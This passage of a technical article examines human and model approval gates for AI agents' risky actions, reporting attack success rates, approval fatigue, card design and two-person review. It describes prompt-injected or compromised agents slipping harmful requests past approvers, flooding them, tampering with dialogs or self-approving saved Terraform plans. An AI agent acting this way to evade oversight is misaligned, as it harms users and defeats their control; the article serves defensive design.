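| One-time code | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Card written by the agent | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Trusted card with only payee and amount | 0% | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted dialog on the agent's machine | 0% | 3% | 54% |
| Full design, with the agent's explanation | 0% | 3% | 54% |
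| Full design, without the explanation | 0% | 3% | 5% |

With an exact approver, the attack success rate fell from 54% with the agent's card to 3% with the trusted card. The remaining 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. The 609 pairs came from only 26 different attacks, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42% to 65% for the agent's card and 0% to 11% for the trusted card.

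People would almost certainly do worse than the exact approver. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the fullest card still approved 24.2% of bad requests. At the opposite extreme, the trusting approver did no better with the trusted card than with the agent's own. With the trusting approver, leaving out the agent's explanation lowered the success rate to 5%, though it would also remove a chance to spot a misunderstanding.

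A short card also let more attacks through when the agent described its actions honestly. The skimming approver missed 20% of attacks with a card that showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% with the full card. The short card has no room for an email's subject, text or extra recipients.

### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested models as approvers, since some agents already send their requests to a model instead of a person. They gave 15 current models from nine companies 34 requests, including 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious. Each model judged every request in three versions, which showed the user's original request with the agent's description, with the trusted card, or with the trusted card but without the agent's explanation. Each model answered each version four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

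The models caught 30% of the attacks when given the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest caught 90% with it. The models could not catch a hidden recipient from the description, because it did not mention one. The description was enough for them to catch 96% of attacks that used a lookalike web address, because the agent had repeated the address. With the card, they did worst on attacks that replaced a value with another plausible one, catching 88%.

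The agent's explanation misled the trusting approver, but it did not mislead the models when they also had the card. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. This is encouraging for automatic review, but it is not evidence about people, who may find a fluent explanation easier to read than a list of arguments.

The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw only the description, but 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid real content, the researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the description. A model could reasonably object that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report the user wanted. The models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw does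 not explain the high catch rate, because the models still caught 92% of attacks if we count as missed every refused attack for which a model mentioned the placeholder.

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 requests, 5 of them bad. At these rates it would catch nearly all 5 and also refuse about 20 harmless ones, or about 160 if the 16% rate applied. A person could then review only the refused requests. Real harmless requests are usually less suspicious than those in the test, so the model would refuse fewer of them, but real attackers can keep adjusting a request until the model accepts it. All the calls in the test cost $8.48, or less than a fifth of a cent per decision.

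The models had an easier task than many approvers, because they could find the attacks by comparing the card with what the user had typed. That comparison would not have revealed an unwritten promise like the one about `reports-archive`.

### The second device made no measurable difference

Kodathala and colleagues report a negative result: a trusted dialog on the agent's own machine did as well as the phone in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver.

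This result follows from the test setup. The dialog and the phone showed the same card, built by the same code, to the same simulated approver. The attacker controlled the agent but never the machine's display, so there was no display tampering for the phone to guard against. Yet the paper defines a compromised agent as able to reach the machine it runs on, so the trials left out the main threat that would justify a second device.

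That threat depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only call a few tools on a remote server may be unable to alter a dialog on the user's screen. If it can run any command with the user's own permissions, it may be able to alter the program that draws the dialog, and the approver would have no way to tell. A sandbox can reduce this risk without requiring approval on a phone. The Verifiable Action Card, for example, relies on a browser that isolates web pages from its own interface.

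The other reason to use the phone is that an outsider can check its signature later. The proofs support this benefit, which success rates can't measure. If a company doesn't need protection from a compromised machine or a record for outsiders, it can start with a trusted dialog, which is cheaper and quicker to use.

The three exceptions all involved standing approvals, which the phone version offered and the dialog version did not. In the scenario where the agent tried to reach a new recipient, standing approvals lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with the skimming approver but raised it from 30% to 70% with the careless one. According to the paper, someone who carelessly grants a standing approval also approves its later uses. That explanation seems incomplete, because ASU's standing approvals are never supposed to cover a new recipient. Each rate comes from only 20 runs.

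### Floods of requests

In another scenario, the agent made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits on requests, the skimming approver always approved one eventually. With ASU's limits, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. Every other design that bound approvals to actions did equally badly.

ASU's lockout after three refusals still leaves the attacker at least three chances. If the approver misses a bad request 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on how often the researchers assumed the approver would make mistakes.

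When the policy set no limit on total spending, an agent could always avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. Splitting payments never worked with ASU's running total.

### What login prompts taught

Companies have already dealt with floods of prompts in their login systems. *Implementing Number Matching*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the usual sequence, in which the user enters a password and then accepts a notification on their phone. Anyone with a stolen password can trigger that notification too, and attackers often send large numbers of them at unsociable hours, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

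The remedy is number matching, in which the login screen shows a number that the user has to type into their phone. UNC's *Microsoft MFA verification process changing February 27 2023* (2023), a notice from an American university, told users that this would replace a prompt they answered by tapping "Yes". When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so a tired user has nothing to type. Microsoft says this prevents accidental approvals. CISA considers it one of the best interim measures, but weaker than login methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys. An attacker can still persuade a user to type in the number.

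Number matching does not protect against agents in the same way it protects logins. At login, a correct match shows that the user is looking at the screen where the request began. An agent's request begins in its own session, which the user may well have open, and a compromised agent can display the right number beside a harmful request. A match would show that Dana is using the agent, but not that she wants the bucket deleted.

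A gateway could ask the approver to type something from the trusted card, such as the number of files the action will delete. This would keep an accidental tap from approving the action and make the approver look at one important fact. After a few dozen requests, though, they would probably copy the number without thinking about it.

A login approval prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password, so a refused prompt may mean that the password has been stolen. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an Australian government advisory, repeats CISA's advice to investigate refusals and to train users to report prompts they don't recognise. A refused request from an agent can be a similar warning. If Dana refuses a deletion she never asked for, someone should find out what the agent had read just before, because a prompt injection may have caused the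 request and could lead the agent to try something else that needs no approval.

### Payment fraud with and without strong authentication

Payments provide large-scale evidence from real people. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), compares payments made with and without strong customer authentication, the legal requirement for two independent proofs of identity. The report covers the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus three neighbouring countries.

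In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the EEA was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to recipients outside the area, it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. These figures support independent approval, but they do not come from a controlled trial. Payments with and without strong authentication include different mixes of shop and online purchases, and the fraud rate by value was 13 times as high for remote card payments as for other card payments.

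Credit transfers, where the payer sends money directly from a bank account, showed the reverse pattern, with more fraud among payments that had strong authentication. The EBA and ECB do not conclude that authentication is ineffective. Banks tend to require it for larger and riskier transfers, and many exempt transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, are unattractive to criminals. Similarly, if an organisation requires approval only for its agents' dangerous actions, the approved actions may cause more losses than the unapproved ones even though the approvals help.

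The type of fraud matters more for agents than these rates. Fraud in which criminals manipulated the payer into sending the money rose from 57% of credit transfer fraud by value in the first half of 2022 to 76% in the second half of 2024. For 2024 as a whole, the share was 74%, or about €1.85 billion of €2.5 billion. In most card fraud, criminals still issue the payment themselves. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports a similar divide in newer figures for Cyprus, where 59% of fraudulent transfers involved a manipulated payer and 97% of card fraud was unauthorised.

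Strong authentication can stop a thief who has only a password, but a customer deceived by the thief will complete every step correctly. EBA (2025) describes strong authentication as still effective against the kinds of fraud it was meant to prevent, but says that countering the manipulation of payers will require new measures. According to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, the European Payments Council more recently reported that criminals combine social engineering with the misuse of legitimate authentication processes.

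Approvers may be even easier to manipulate when the request comes from an agent. A fraudster has to contact the victim and win their trust, whereas an agent already works for the approver, has the details of the task and has a plausible reason to ask. If stronger approvals make forgery impossible, attackers will probably work harder to make harmful requests look reasonable.

Better information on the payment screen solves only part of this problem. Since October 2025, European payment companies have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number before the customer authorises a transfer. The Paypers' *Staying ahead of modern payment fraud* describes the check as highly effective against genuine mistakes but more limited against sophisticated fraud, because criminals may control an account with a matching name. Trusted rendering probably has a similar limit, because an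 approver can see an accurate description of an action and still believe a false reason for it.

Approval can also determine who bears a loss. The European Banking Authority reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, mainly because scams had tricked them into making the payments themselves. Their share was 38% for card payments. A company that sells an agent with signed approvals could similarly cite the customer's signature as a reason not to cover a loss.

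### A valid signature and the wrong purchase

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined Google's AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate* and found that a purchase with valid signatures can still fail to reflect what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used to prepare it. The signatures protect the details of a purchase only after signing, so they do not cover the product listings, messages and tool results that determined those details.

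The researchers catalogued 48 threats and rated 8 of them as high risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol. They demonstrated all 8 on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment existed. The results show that these failures are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50 and needed to sign limits in advance because they would be away during the purchase. The merchant influenced the agent before the user signed, and the resulting limits allowed $80 and did not restrict who could receive the money. The user saw the higher limit, accepted the explanation for it and signed. The later $80 purchase was within the signed limits, so every signature check passed.

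No fixed code compared the signed limits with the user's request. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted screen show the exact maximum, state clearly when the permission allows any recipient, and reject a maximum above the one the user set. They also recommend that the agent treat the merchant's text as information about the product, never as a reason to widen the permission.

Two other papers also find that a signature does not prove the result is what the person wanted. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of online shops, describes signed payment permissions as strong evidence for the facts they contain, but not for whether the cart matched the person's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that systems can reliably prove that someone's key signed, but that proving the person understood and intended the result remains an open problem.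 The gap between the two is widest when a person approves a general goal and several agents then decide how to reach it.

Mastercard calls its record of what a shopper authorised "Verifiable Intent". *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) criticises this name, arguing that software can check whether an action obeys a rule but can only estimate whether it is what the user wanted. It proposes that systems report the two separately, with a pass or fail for the rule and an estimate, clearly marked as uncertain, for the intention. In the camera purchase, for example, code can check "no more than $50" but not whether the user would be happy with that particular camera. An estimate such as "94% likely to match your request" could still give people false confidence, as the ticks in the Grunde-McLaughlin study may have done.

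A signed record still helps when people disagree about what happened. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that Mastercard's record helps settle disputes after a bad purchase but does not prevent the purchase.

### Delays, lost phones and unattended jobs

Almost all of the delay in an approval comes from the person, not the software. In laptop tests, ASU took 3.5 milliseconds to hold a call and 3.4 to check the approver's signature, not counting network time. Across 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, Kodathala and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 approval requests per task, ranging from 0.3 to 1.6 depending on the kind of work. If each request took 33 seconds, the median for the fullest card in the Hossain study, a person whose agent did 100 such tasks a day would spend about 41 minutes a day on approvals. This does not include time spent finding the phone or returning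 to interrupted work.

If an approver loses their phone, approvals stop unless the company has already registered a second device or approver. The replacement must go through the same protected registration as the original, which takes time, and people waiting for urgent work will be tempted to skip that step. A passkey that synchronises across devices is easier to recover, but it must not synchronise to the laptop where the agent runs.

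Replacing a key can also make past signatures impossible to verify. Aviv and colleagues warn that this may happen if the company has not recorded which keys it trusted when the signatures were made. The company therefore has to keep old public keys, with the dates when they were valid, for as long as it might need to prove an approval. Laws that require companies to delete personal data can conflict with this, because the company may have to erase evidence it would need in a dispute.

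Signed approvals are hardest to use with unattended jobs. If an agent needs an answer overnight, it can wait until somebody wakes up or act under limits that someone signed the day before. Waiting is safe, but the agent may lose a night's work, and an approval request with a short deadline may expire before anyone sees it.

Signing limits in advance avoids the delay, but payment data suggest that it carries some risk. European rules let a customer authenticate once for a series of recurring card payments, or for later charges that the merchant starts. In 2024, about 0.13% of the value of remote recurring payments and 0.12% to 0.15% of the value of merchant-initiated ones was fraudulent, compared with 0.091% for all remote card payments. Payments to recipients the customer had marked as trusted had less fraud than average when made by card, but more when made by credit transfer. These figures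 do not predict the risk of a standing approval for an agent, because merchants are not agents and the payments differ in other ways. They do suggest that naming a trusted recipient in advance does not by itself make later payments safe, and that someone should check what an agent did overnight while there is still time to reverse it.

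## Which actions should wait for a person, and what each request should contain

The calculation used earlier for deletions also works as a rule of thumb for choosing which actions should wait for a person. It is worth asking when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

An action should wait for a person only if the loss the approver is expected to prevent is greater than the loss caused by asking, *c*. The latter consists of the approver's time, the delay, the harmless actions they refuse by mistake, and the reduced attention they give to later requests.

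The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Delete a production table with no backup | Delete the same table with a backup | Read an ordinary file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong (*p*) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance the approver catches it (*r*) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss (*L*) | $200,000 | $5,960 | $1 |
| Expected saving from asking | $200 | $5.96 | $0.0005 |
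| Cost of asking (*c*) | $5 | $5 | $0.25 |
| Decision | Ask | Ask, but only just | Don't ask |

The second column assumes that the backup works 98% of the time. A wrong deletion costs $2,000 in lost work when the backup works and $200,000 when it fails. About two-thirds of the average loss comes from the chance that the backup fails, so a company that tests its backups can let its agents ask for confirmation less often.

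Asking about the ordinary file would be worthwhile only if the agent picked the wrong one more than half the time. Asking is easier to justify for a file of passwords, because a leak might cost $50,000 and the expected saving would be $25. But few tasks need such a file, and a fixed rule denying access would protect it without relying on anyone's attention.

### Estimating the numbers

Nobody knows *p* for a single call, but a company can use its approval log to estimate *p* × *r* for a type of call, which is the share of requests that were wrong and that the approver refused. If approvers rightly refused 2 of 1,000 table deletions, and each of those 2 would have cost $200,000, asking saved about $400 per request.

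If a log of 1,000 requests contains no such refusals, their true share could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Asking before a $200,000 mistake might then be worth as much as $600 each time, so the lack of refusals is no reason to remove that confirmation step. Asking before a $100 mistake would be worth at most 30 cents, so the company can safely stop.

AWS recommends sorting actions by what they do and which resource they affect, then adjusting for signals such as an unusual frequency, time of day or source. In the rule, these signals raise *p*. An agent that deletes one log file every night doesn't need approval for the next deletion, but if it deletes forty at noon, it may have misunderstood something.

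If *r* is close to zero, asking is pointless no matter how large the loss. An approver who sees only an unreadable script can't judge it, so it is better to block the script and have the agent propose the change in a form that software can check.

### A simulated comparison of policies

Kodathala and colleagues compared several policies for when software should ask for approval, using 21,840 simulated trials. Each session had ten tasks, and each prompt made the simulated approver more likely to accept the next one. Under their central assumption about fatigue, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the software never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees.

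Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that the policy allowed without a prompt, and about 6 came from harmful requests that the approver accepted. The narrow policy therefore nearly solved careless approval, but lost most of the benefit because it left out too many harmful actions. Adding those actions to the list might work better than either policy, if they are rare in ordinary work and so add few prompts.

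The policies ranked differently when the researchers assumed more or less fatigue, and no people took part, so the narrow policy's 4-point advantage over asking about everything is not a reason to copy that policy. Asking about everything would work best with an approver who never tired, but one who tired after three prompts would need a very short list of actions to confirm.

### What to put on the card

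AWS and Google both hold some administrative changes until a second person approves them, but they show that person different information. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers see who made the request, the operation, the account and region, and the requester's comments. If an agent makes the request, any description of the consequences has to come from the agent's own comments. Google's *Multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2024) describes a more useful request, which shows who the change affects and the configuration before and after it.

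An agent's request should also quote the user's original instruction word for word, as Hossain and colleagues recommend, so that the approver compares the action with what the user asked for rather than with a memory of it. If the software could not find a piece of information, the request should show "unknown" instead of a blank.

### Deadlines and expiry

A held action needs a deadline for the approver to answer and an expiry time after which an unused approval is no longer valid.

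Providers set very different deadlines for approval. AWS gives approvers 24 hours and counts silence as a rejection (*Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*). Google gives them three days (*Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*). Dynamic, which makes software for cryptocurrency wallets, allows eight hours (*Admin action approvals*). Fireblocks, which safeguards digital assets, allows seven days for most decisions by a group of administrators but only 48 hours for granting someone the right to sign transactions (*Approval and signing notification expiration*). In all these cases, the change doesn't go ahead if nobody answers.

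AWS and Google carry out a change as soon as they have the necessary approvals, so an approved action has almost no time to become outdated. But a request can become outdated before it is approved, because an approver may open it in the morning and answer it in the evening. The gateway should therefore refresh the card whenever someone opens it and compare the important facts again just before release. AWS does one such check by running the operation only if the requester still has permission for it at the time of approval.

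The limits below are suggested starting points for agents, not figures from a standard.

| Request | Approver | Deadline, and what happens without an answer | Expiry after approval | What forces a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete production data | The owner of the data, plus a second person if there is no tested backup | 24 hours; the data stays | 15 minutes | A different target, new or changed records, a new program using the data, or a missing backup |
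| Send a message | The person whose name is on it | 8 hours; it stays a draft | 10 minutes | Any change to the recipients, text or attachments, or a new reply in the conversation |
| Disable an old key | The owner of the system that the key opens | 24 hours; the old key keeps working, unless it has leaked | 1 hour | Any use of the old key since the card appeared |
| Change infrastructure | An engineer responsible for that environment | 24 hours; nothing changes | 1 hour | A new plan, or any change to the systems it covers |

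### Deleting production data

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear up after a database migration, and the agent wants to delete a table called `orders_eu`. The gateway could show the owner this card:

```
DELETE TABLE        orders_eu
Environment         PRODUCTION (account "shop-live")
Records             1,204,118, counted today at 14:02
Used by             invoicing, 11 minutes ago
                    tax report, 30 September
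Last backup         last night
Last restore test   3 September 2026, successful
User's request      "Remove the tables left over from the migration"
Without an answer   the table stays
```

The record count, which follows the name and environment on the card, may be the first fact to raise doubts, since a leftover table would probably not hold 1.2 million records. The list of programs then shows that the table is still in use, because invoicing used it 11 minutes ago. To build that list, the gateway needs access records that go back at least as far as the longest cycle in the business. With only 14 days of records, the list would omit the tax report.

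The card gives the time of the count because stored figures can be old. AWS updates the recorded size of a backup in its database service DynamoDB only about every six hours. A gateway that compared such a figure before and after approval could miss every change in between, so it needs a fresh count for the final check. If the table is too busy for the counts to match exactly, the owner should stop new writes first, though a table that still receives hundreds of records an hour is a poor candidate for deletion.

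The date of the last restore test matters more than the date of the last backup, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete. If no restore test has succeeded, the card should show this at the top and the gateway should ask a second person to confirm.

The database can also block deletions itself. When DynamoDB's deletion protection is on, AWS rejects any request to delete the table until someone turns the protection off in a separate step. An agent's credential shouldn't include permission to change that setting, and the gateway should treat turning it off as part of the deletion, with the same card and approver. AWS's *dynamodb-table-deletion-protection-enabled* describes an automatic check that flags tables without the protection.

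DynamoDB has another safeguard that changes *L*. If a table has point-in-time recovery switched on, deleting it creates a backup of its final state, which AWS keeps for 35 days at no extra charge. That is long enough for someone to notice that a monthly job has failed, but not a quarterly one. The card for a protected table could replace the general warning with the last date the company can restore it.

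### Sending a message

The confirmation card for a message should list every recipient, including blind copies, with the full address next to the display name. For a group address, it should give the number of members and note if any are outside the company, since `project-team` might include a client. The card should then show the full text as recipients will see it, not a summary.

The approver should be able to open each attachment from the card and see where its contents came from. That information was missing in the invoice case.

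The best approver is usually the person whose name appears on the message, because they know the recipient and will have to answer for both the tone and the facts. If they edit the message before approving it, the gateway should build a new card from the edited text and bind the approval to that version. Otherwise, the gateway may reject the message because the digest has changed, or send the old version.

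A new reply in the conversation should also require a new approval request. Suppose an agent drafts a final reminder about an unpaid bill, and the customer then writes that they paid this morning. The draft hasn't changed, but the approver would no longer want to send it.

Mass mailings need a different card, because nobody will read 10,000 addresses. The card can show the number of recipients, the rule that selected them (for example, "customers with an order in September") and any recipients who don't seem to fit. The gateway has to lock the list at approval. If it ran the selection again before sending, the message could go to people the approver had no chance to exclude.

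Many messages, such as a note to one colleague about a changed meeting time, do little harm if they are wrong. A company could require confirmation only for messages that go to outsiders, have an attachment or reach more than a few people.

### Rotating a key

Key rotation is dangerous mainly when one call both issues the new key and cancels the old one. It is safer in four steps:

1. Issue the new key while the old one still works.
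2. Move each service to the new key.
3. Disable the old key in a way that someone can reverse.
4. Delete the old key.

The first step breaks nothing, and a mistake in the second affects one service at a time. The third can make services fail together, so it should wait for approval. The fourth makes it impossible to return to the old key, so it needs a separate approval, given after the company has seen that everything works without that key.

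The card for the third step should list every service that has used the old key, when each last used it, and whether each has switched to the new key. For example, on 7 October the card might show that 11 of 12 services have switched, and that the twelfth, a payroll job, last used the old key on 30 September. Disabling the old key then would stop payroll at the end of the month, even though the key looks idle. The overlap period, in which both keys work, has to last until the payroll job has run once with the new key.

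The card should also show who can switch the old key back on, how long that takes, and the last date it can be done. Some issuers don't let users disable a key without deleting it. In that case, the third and fourth steps become one, and the card has to include a plain warning that nobody can reverse the combined step.

If nobody answers a routine request, the old key should keep working, because that does no harm. If the key has leaked, an attacker may keep using it while the request waits, so the gateway should contact a second person within minutes. The company should decide beforehand whether to disable a leaked key if nobody replies. If the key opens customer records, the outage from disabling it may do less harm than leaving it active.

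AWS requires a group's approval for very few actions of this kind. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists the operations the service covers, and the main one involving keys is importing a root certificate's public key into AWS's payment service. That key determines which other keys the system will trust later, so one person who changed it could undermine all of them. The list does not include ordinary key rotation or deleting a storage bucket or database table. A company that wants group approval for those actions has to build it into its own gateway.

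### Changing infrastructure

Infrastructure tools already provide a good basis for an approval card. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, compares a written description of servers, networks and databases with what exists, then computes a plan of the changes needed. A user can save the plan and apply it later. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, Terraform then makes only the changes in that plan, even on another machine, so an approval is already largely tied to the changes the person reviewed.

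According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation because supplying the file counts as approval. This includes plans that delete resources. An agent that can run the command with a working credential can therefore approve its own plan. The gateway should hold both the credential and the saved plan, and apply the plan only after a person has approved its digest.

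The card should put everything the plan will destroy first:

```
DESTROYED   database "orders-db" (an empty one will replace it)
DESTROYED   disk "uploads-2"
CHANGED     web server memory: 512 MB now, 256 MB afterwards
ADDED       3 resources (show list)
Account     "shop-live", PRODUCTION
```

A database that will be replaced should be listed among the items to be destroyed, because the new one starts empty. In a list of forty changes, an approver could easily mistake "replace" for an upgrade. AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* describes a similar preview for CloudFormation that shows whether a change will delete or replace critical resources.

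Terraform also detects some outdated plans. An answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that each record of the infrastructure has a serial number that increases with every new version. Terraform stores this number in the plan and refuses to apply the plan if the latest record has a different one. When Terraform refuses, a gateway can compute a new plan and ask the person again.

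The serial number doesn't reveal changes that someone made by hand and Terraform never recorded. In an AWS example about CloudFormation, a team gives a program 128 MB of memory, and an engineer raises it to 512 MB by hand during an outage. Another developer, who doesn't know about the change, later sets the written description to 256 MB. This looks like an increase from the old description, but it would halve the memory the program actually has and might bring the outage back. To prevent this, AWS offers a preview that compares the actual state, the last deployed version and the version the user wants. The approval card needs to show at least the actual state and the new version.

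HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* warns that a plan file contains a full copy of the configuration and its variables, which may include passwords, so the gateway must protect the file and leave secrets off the card. Terraform also can't detect whether the credential used to apply a plan reaches the same resources as the one used to compute it. The gateway has to check that both credentials belong to the account on the card.

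The approver should be someone who has permission to make the change themselves. For changes to its settings, Google requires a reviewer to have both the right to review requests and the right to change that setting. Google also blocks a new request while another one for a settings change is pending. The same block suits infrastructure changes, because applying one plan can make another pending plan wrong.

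### When two people should approve

Hossain's volunteers approved about 24% of bad requests even with the best card. If two people each miss 24% of bad requests independently, both will miss about 6% of them (0.24 × 0.24). The 6% is only a calculation, because nobody in that study worked in pairs.

Real reviewers are rarely independent. The table shows how much the benefit shrinks under some invented assumptions, each of which keeps the first reviewer's average at 24%.

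| Assumption | Bad requests that both approve |
|---|---|
| The two reviewers' mistakes are independent | 6% |
| Half of the bad requests are hard (44% missed) and half are easy (4% missed) | 10% |
| The second reviewer copies the first one's approval half the time | 15% |
| Both always reach the same decision | 24% |

The second row assumes no contact between the reviewers. They still tend to miss the same requests, because both read the same card and so lack the same facts. If the card is false, as the display was at Bybit, both may approve every time. A second reviewer adds more if they check a different source, such as the storage provider's console. The software should hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided, to reduce copying.

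The person who gave the agent its task is also a weak second reviewer, because they want the task finished and may share the mistaken belief that led to the request. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, which covers protecting backups, recommends that nobody hold more than one of the roles of requester, administrator and approver. AWS also advises companies to manage the approval team from a separate AWS organisation, so that an attacker who takes over the main one doesn't also control the team. Once a team is active, its administrator can't replace an approver without the team's consent.

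Adding reviewers without requiring more approvals can let more bad requests through, because more people have a chance to approve one by mistake. Suppose any two of five people can approve a deletion, all five vote, and refusals don't end the vote. If each person independently misses 24% of bad requests, the chance that at least two approve a given one is about 35%, compared with 24% for a single reviewer. Dynamic rejects a request at the first refusal, so a bad request passes only if the first two people to answer both approve it. The chance of that is about 6%.

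Adding a second approver also blocks more harmless requests. With the fullest card, each volunteer refused about 14% of them, so two independent reviewers would block about 26%. In the earlier example of a table without a backup, wrong deletions cost an average of $400 per request if nobody reviews them. An independent second reviewer would save about $73 of that, and one who copies the first reviewer half the time would save about $36. Both savings are well above the $5 needed to justify a second reviewer. For the table with a backup, a second reviewer would save at most about $2, so one person is enough.

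Groups also stop working when people leave or lose interest. AWS calls an approver inactive if they have not responded in two or more sessions. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduces test requests that show who still answers, and AWS recommends sending them every 90 days. These tests only measure whether approvers respond. To test their judgement as well, a company could occasionally include a plainly wrong request, on a test system, and see who refuses it. Over time, this would give the company an estimate of *r* for its own approvers.

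Each approver also needs a way to answer that the agent can't use. Since February 2026, AWS (2026) has emailed approvers a six-digit code, valid for ten minutes, which they must enter to complete a vote. The code helps protect against someone who finds an approver's session open. It gives less protection if the agent can read the approver's email, so a company that uses such codes should keep its agents out of those mailboxes.

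### Acceptance tests

Before relying on a confirmation gate, a company should test it on disposable data. After each test, the tester should inspect the storage, mailbox or server directly, because the agent's report and the approval log may both be wrong.

| What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Approves the deletion of one test bucket | That bucket disappears and everything else is unchanged |
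| Refuses the deletion | The bucket and its contents are exactly as before |
| Lets the deadline pass, then answers "yes" | Nothing happens, and the agent has to ask again |
| Changes one argument after approval | The enforcement point rejects the call |
| Waits until an approval has expired, then uses it | The enforcement point rejects the call |
| Uses an approval a second time, including after restoring the agent to an earlier state | The enforcement point rejects the call |
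| Adds a file to the bucket after the approver has seen the card | The gateway sends a new request with the new count |
| Makes the approval log unavailable | The action doesn't run |

The first test matters as much as the rest, because a gate that rejects everything would pass the other seven. The tester should also repeat the refusal test through each route the agent has to the same resource, including any command line or second credential.

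The company should run the tests again after every update to the agent's software. When Kodathala and colleagues tested three releases of one framework, the newest no longer ran an action twice if the same approval arrived again. But it still allowed the action to change after approval, a fault that a public report had listed as affecting only older releases.
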